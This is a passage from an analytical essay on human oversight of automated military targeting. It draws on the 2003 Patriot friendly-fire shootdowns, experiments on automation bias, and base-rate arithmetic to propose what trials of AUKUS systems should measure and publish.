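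Patriot's screens show the computer's conclusions as icons, according to MIT Technology Review, so the crew saw the classification but not the evidence for it. They made one check, an electronic query known as IFF (identification friend or foe), which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically with a code. The Tornado didn't reply, most likely because a power failure had disabled its equipment without triggering a cockpit warning. But the software already counted a missing reply among the signs of a hostile missile, so the check largely repeated evidence used in the classification.

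A missing reply was also weak evidence. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that this encrypted form of IFF performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many exercises. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted form, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. A query in that form might also have failed if the Tornado's equipment had no power. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through another battery and lacked a wide picture of the airspace. The British inquiry thought a better picture would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado as friendly.

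The inquiry listed several contributing causes besides the faulty IFF. The software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered models from around the world, not just the Iraqi threat. The rules of engagement did too little to protect a misclassified friendly aircraft. Crews had learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and their training had not focused on identifying false alarms. The inquiry also criticised the planning of aircraft routes and the instructions for flying without IFF.

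Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because its flight path was changing and the software would have reclassified it. But if it had been a real missile, it might have killed the Patriot crew while they waited. US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules and without negligence, and attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's IFF failure, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British explanation is more useful, because some equipment is bound to fail in a war with thousands of flights, and crews need another way to notice the error.

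### The F/A-18

After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before Patriot fired. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who has worked with Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years, describes the arrangement in *Patriot Wars*. Crews could leave the system in automatic mode, in which it fires unless a person stops it, but they put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready status.

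On 2 April, two F/A-18s were flying near Karbala in central Iraq on their way back to their carrier. A Patriot battery reported one of them to a command centre as an Iraqi missile, and the centre designated its path as a missile track. Seconds later, another battery reported a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery and the troops under its protection. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's finding that the matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident".

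The two reports may not have been independent. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. *Machine Failing* (2024) explains that Patriot radars working close together and tracking the same aircraft could produce "ghost tracks" that looked like ballistic missiles. If that happened here, the same fault produced both reports, and the second should not have made anyone more confident in the first.

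The officer directing the batteries then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer wanted only to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile that didn't exist and found the F/A-18 instead. In its summary, as The Washington Post reported it, Central Command said only that the command centre ordered the launch. On Hawley's account, the precaution introduced after the Tornado incident worked only if everyone remembered that bringing launchers to ready in automatic mode would cause them to fire.

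An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the missile in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command ultimately announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Why the crews trusted the system

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, among friendly aircraft, where misidentification is far more likely. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it advised against using the automatic mode. This guidance changed after the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot appeared to do well against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrive too fast for people to control each step of an interception.

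Training had also focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years, according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), and some of the skills officers needed to keep track of everything else in the air had "atrophied". A series of tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) found that this information had not reached operator training. The Army board called Patriot "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard".

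Boredom was also part of the problem. The general who asked for Hawley's study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are poor at watching a system that almost always works, and training can reduce this difficulty but probably not remove it. Hawley writes that the Pentagon's requirement for "positive human control" had little effect on air defence, because officials considered it met by little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

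Patriot did its main job well, though. According to the Defense Science Board, it engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused any damage or deaths among coalition forces. The board still recommended more operator oversight and control. It accepted that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic system, but there had been few missiles and many friendly aircraft in Iraq.

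After the second loss, the Air Force's first response went further, prohibiting Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. As Hawley points out, there is often too little time to ask permission to stop a ballistic missile, so the restriction effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, but if they had, the restriction could have led to deaths.

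The Army later taught crews that the system can be wrong and how to question its classifications. Even so, Hawley reported in 2017 that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script.

### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias means accepting a machine's advice too readily. An operator may follow a wrong recommendation, as the Patriot crews did, or overlook a danger because the machine gave no alarm. The opposite error, often called algorithm aversion, is to distrust the machine and reject advice that is good enough to use. A Patriot crew would make this error if it insisted on examining every track during a mass missile attack.

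The psychologists Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both forms of automation bias in 1999, in a simulated flight task with 80 students. Only some students had a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. When the computer failed to report an event, the students using it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without it. When it recommended something that the other instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65 percent of the time. The students were not trained pilots, but Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, conclude from aviation accidents that poor interfaces contribute to the bias even among highly trained users.

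A 2024 experiment led by Colin Holbrook at the University of California, Merced, resembled targeting more closely. More than 500 people took part in two studies. They briefly saw pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then saw one again without its mark and decided whether to fire a missile from a drone. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, the same as guessing.

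This result is worrying for any system that asks a person to approve a symbol, because that person, like the participants, has nothing to check the advice against. The robot's advice was worthless by design, so the result does not show what happens with good advice. It also does not show how soldiers would behave if they could look at the target again.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested who is most likely to accept advice. The study gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task, with help from a human or an AI described as more or less competent. People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust it. Those who knew a little were more prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty and the adviser's described competence also made a difference. A short introductory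 course might therefore make some operators worse, by giving them confidence in AI before they have learned how it fails.

Most of these participants were civilians. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) says that automation bias and algorithm aversion have not been tested enough for military decision aids. It compares people at the US Military Academy with the general public, and suggests reasons why officers might be more prone to automation bias than civilians, including pressure to decide faster and a lack of training in the technical risks of AI. People at a military academy are a better sample than the general public, but a study can hardly reproduce 23 hours of boredom or the fear of an incoming missile.

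None of these four studies measured how often a trained crew at a real console catches a wrong target. They show that people will probably miss some of the software's errors, but not how often this would happen with an AUKUS vehicle.

### How many false alarms get through

Even an operator who catches most errors may approve many wrong targets if hostile objects are rare. In a hypothetical case, software examines 1,000 contacts, of which 20 are hostile. It flags 95 percent of the hostile contacts (19) and 5 percent of the rest (49), so only 19 of its 68 flags, or 28 percent, are correct.

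Suppose the operator keeps every true alarm and rejects 60 percent of the false ones. About 20 false alarms remain beside the 19 true ones, so the share of correct flags rises only to about 49 percent. If the operator approved an attack on every remaining flag, about half the attacks would hit the wrong thing. The table compares this with other ways of responding to the same 68 flags. The figures are averages, so some are fractions.

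| Operator's response | True alarms kept | False alarms kept | Share of kept flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every flag | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| Rejects 60% of false alarms and no true ones | 19 | 19.6 | 49% |
| Rejects 60% of false alarms and 20% of true ones | 15.2 | 19.6 | 44% |
| Rejects 60% of all flags at random | 7.6 | 19.6 | 28% |

The operator in the last row refuses flags most often, but the flags they accept are no more reliable than before, and 12 of the 20 hostile contacts escape. Scepticism helps only if the operator has information that separates true alarms from false ones.

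For 90 percent of the kept flags to be right, the operator would have to reject about 96 percent of the false flags without rejecting any correct ones. If better software flagged only 1 percent of harmless contacts instead of 5 percent, an operator who rejected 60 percent of the false flags would have 83 percent of the kept flags right.

Patriot's real figures show the same effect. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the main campaign, and Patriot shot down two aircraft, or one per 20,500 sorties. But US Patriot units carried out only 11 engagements, as Hawley notes, so 18 percent of their engagements killed people on their own side. The Defense Science Board similarly concluded that, with some 60 Patriot units watching so many flights, there were potentially millions of observations of friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely failure could bring one down.

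The Tornado met all the software's criteria for a missile, so a system that operates "human by exception" might not have referred it to a person.

### People also make mistakes

Supporters of targeting software can reply that people kill the wrong targets through their own mistakes. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacking fighter might.

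An automatic rule that compared the aircraft's altitude over time might have prevented that report. *Machine Failing* points out that the display did not show the rate of climb or descent, so operators had to work it out during combat from readings taken at different times. An engineer who had served on ships with earlier versions of the system had argued in the 1970s for displaying this rate. By another account, Aegis had automatically given the airliner a new track number, and the crew were reading the altitude of an American aircraft that now had the old one. In both accounts, the system had accurate data that its users could not easily access.

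Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a mistake he made in 2009 while commanding a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. He gave permission to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. But he opposes letting a machine make the decision in close ground combat, where judging whether someone is a threat depends heavily on context and intent. He considers autonomous weapons more plausible in open ocean or at high altitude.

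The evidence fits that distinction fairly well. Patriot intercepted ballistic missiles that people could hardly have stopped by hand, but it was much less reliable at telling friendly aircraft from missiles. The Vincennes case and the Rangers' mistake show that software should be judged against human performance, which is far from perfect. They don't show that software would do better at identifying people near a village.

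A fair test would compare people alone, software alone, and people using the software on the same contacts. The third group won't necessarily do best, because operators can reject correct flags and bad software can make good operators perform worse, as in Holbrook's experiment. The students in the 1999 experiment did worse with the computer than without it on the events it missed, but a computer that missed very few events might still have helped them overall.

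### What a trial should publish

Some of the necessary measurements are simple, and the governments did not publish them for the officer who approved simulated strikes in the RAAIT trials. A trial of an AUKUS system should report at least the following:

- Time per decision, from the moment the operator can see the evidence to the moment of approval or refusal. An average can hide very hasty approvals, so the report should include the shortest times and the number of decisions per hour.
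- Rate of refusal, separately for correct and incorrect recommendations. A single rate would make the operator who rejects flags at random look like the most careful one.
- Errors caught, as a share of all the wrong recommendations that the operator received. The report should also count hostile objects that the software did not flag and the operator found anyway.
- Time to stop an engagement, from the first sign of a mistake to an order that takes effect.
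- The results of operators who did the same task without the software.

Workload strongly affects the first measurement. In *Britain’s plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity*, Schwarz cites a report that Maven, an American system that NATO has bought, could let small army teams make up to 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. If ten people shared that work equally, each would have 36 seconds per decision. That might be plenty for moving a supply truck, but it is less time than the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had.

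A cancel button that works in a tenth of a second is of little use if the people around it need five minutes to decide to press it. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg accidentally shot down an American F/A-18. Somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes the Navy's finding that the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

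To measure how many of the machine's errors operators catch, testers have to know which recommendations are wrong. They can plant false targets among the real ones without telling the operators how many there are or when they will appear. According to extracts that Hawley quotes, the Defense Science Board wanted Patriot crews to train on scenarios with surprises of this kind. The planted errors should be about as rare as real ones, because people who expect one every few minutes will pay more attention than a crew at the end of a quiet night. This makes realistic trials long and expensive.

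Testers also need to plant enough errors. If operators miss a share *q* of errors, and each error is an independent test, they have a (1 − *q*)ⁿ chance of catching all *n*. With 10 planted errors, a crew that misses 26 percent of errors still has about a 5 percent chance of a perfect score, so a perfect score on 10 errors is weak evidence of a low miss rate. With 60 planted errors, a crew would have to miss only about 5 percent of errors to have the same chance.

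The governments could publish how many wrong recommendations operators received, how many they refused and how long they took, without showing an enemy how to hide a tank. They could still keep secret which disguises fooled the software and the operators.
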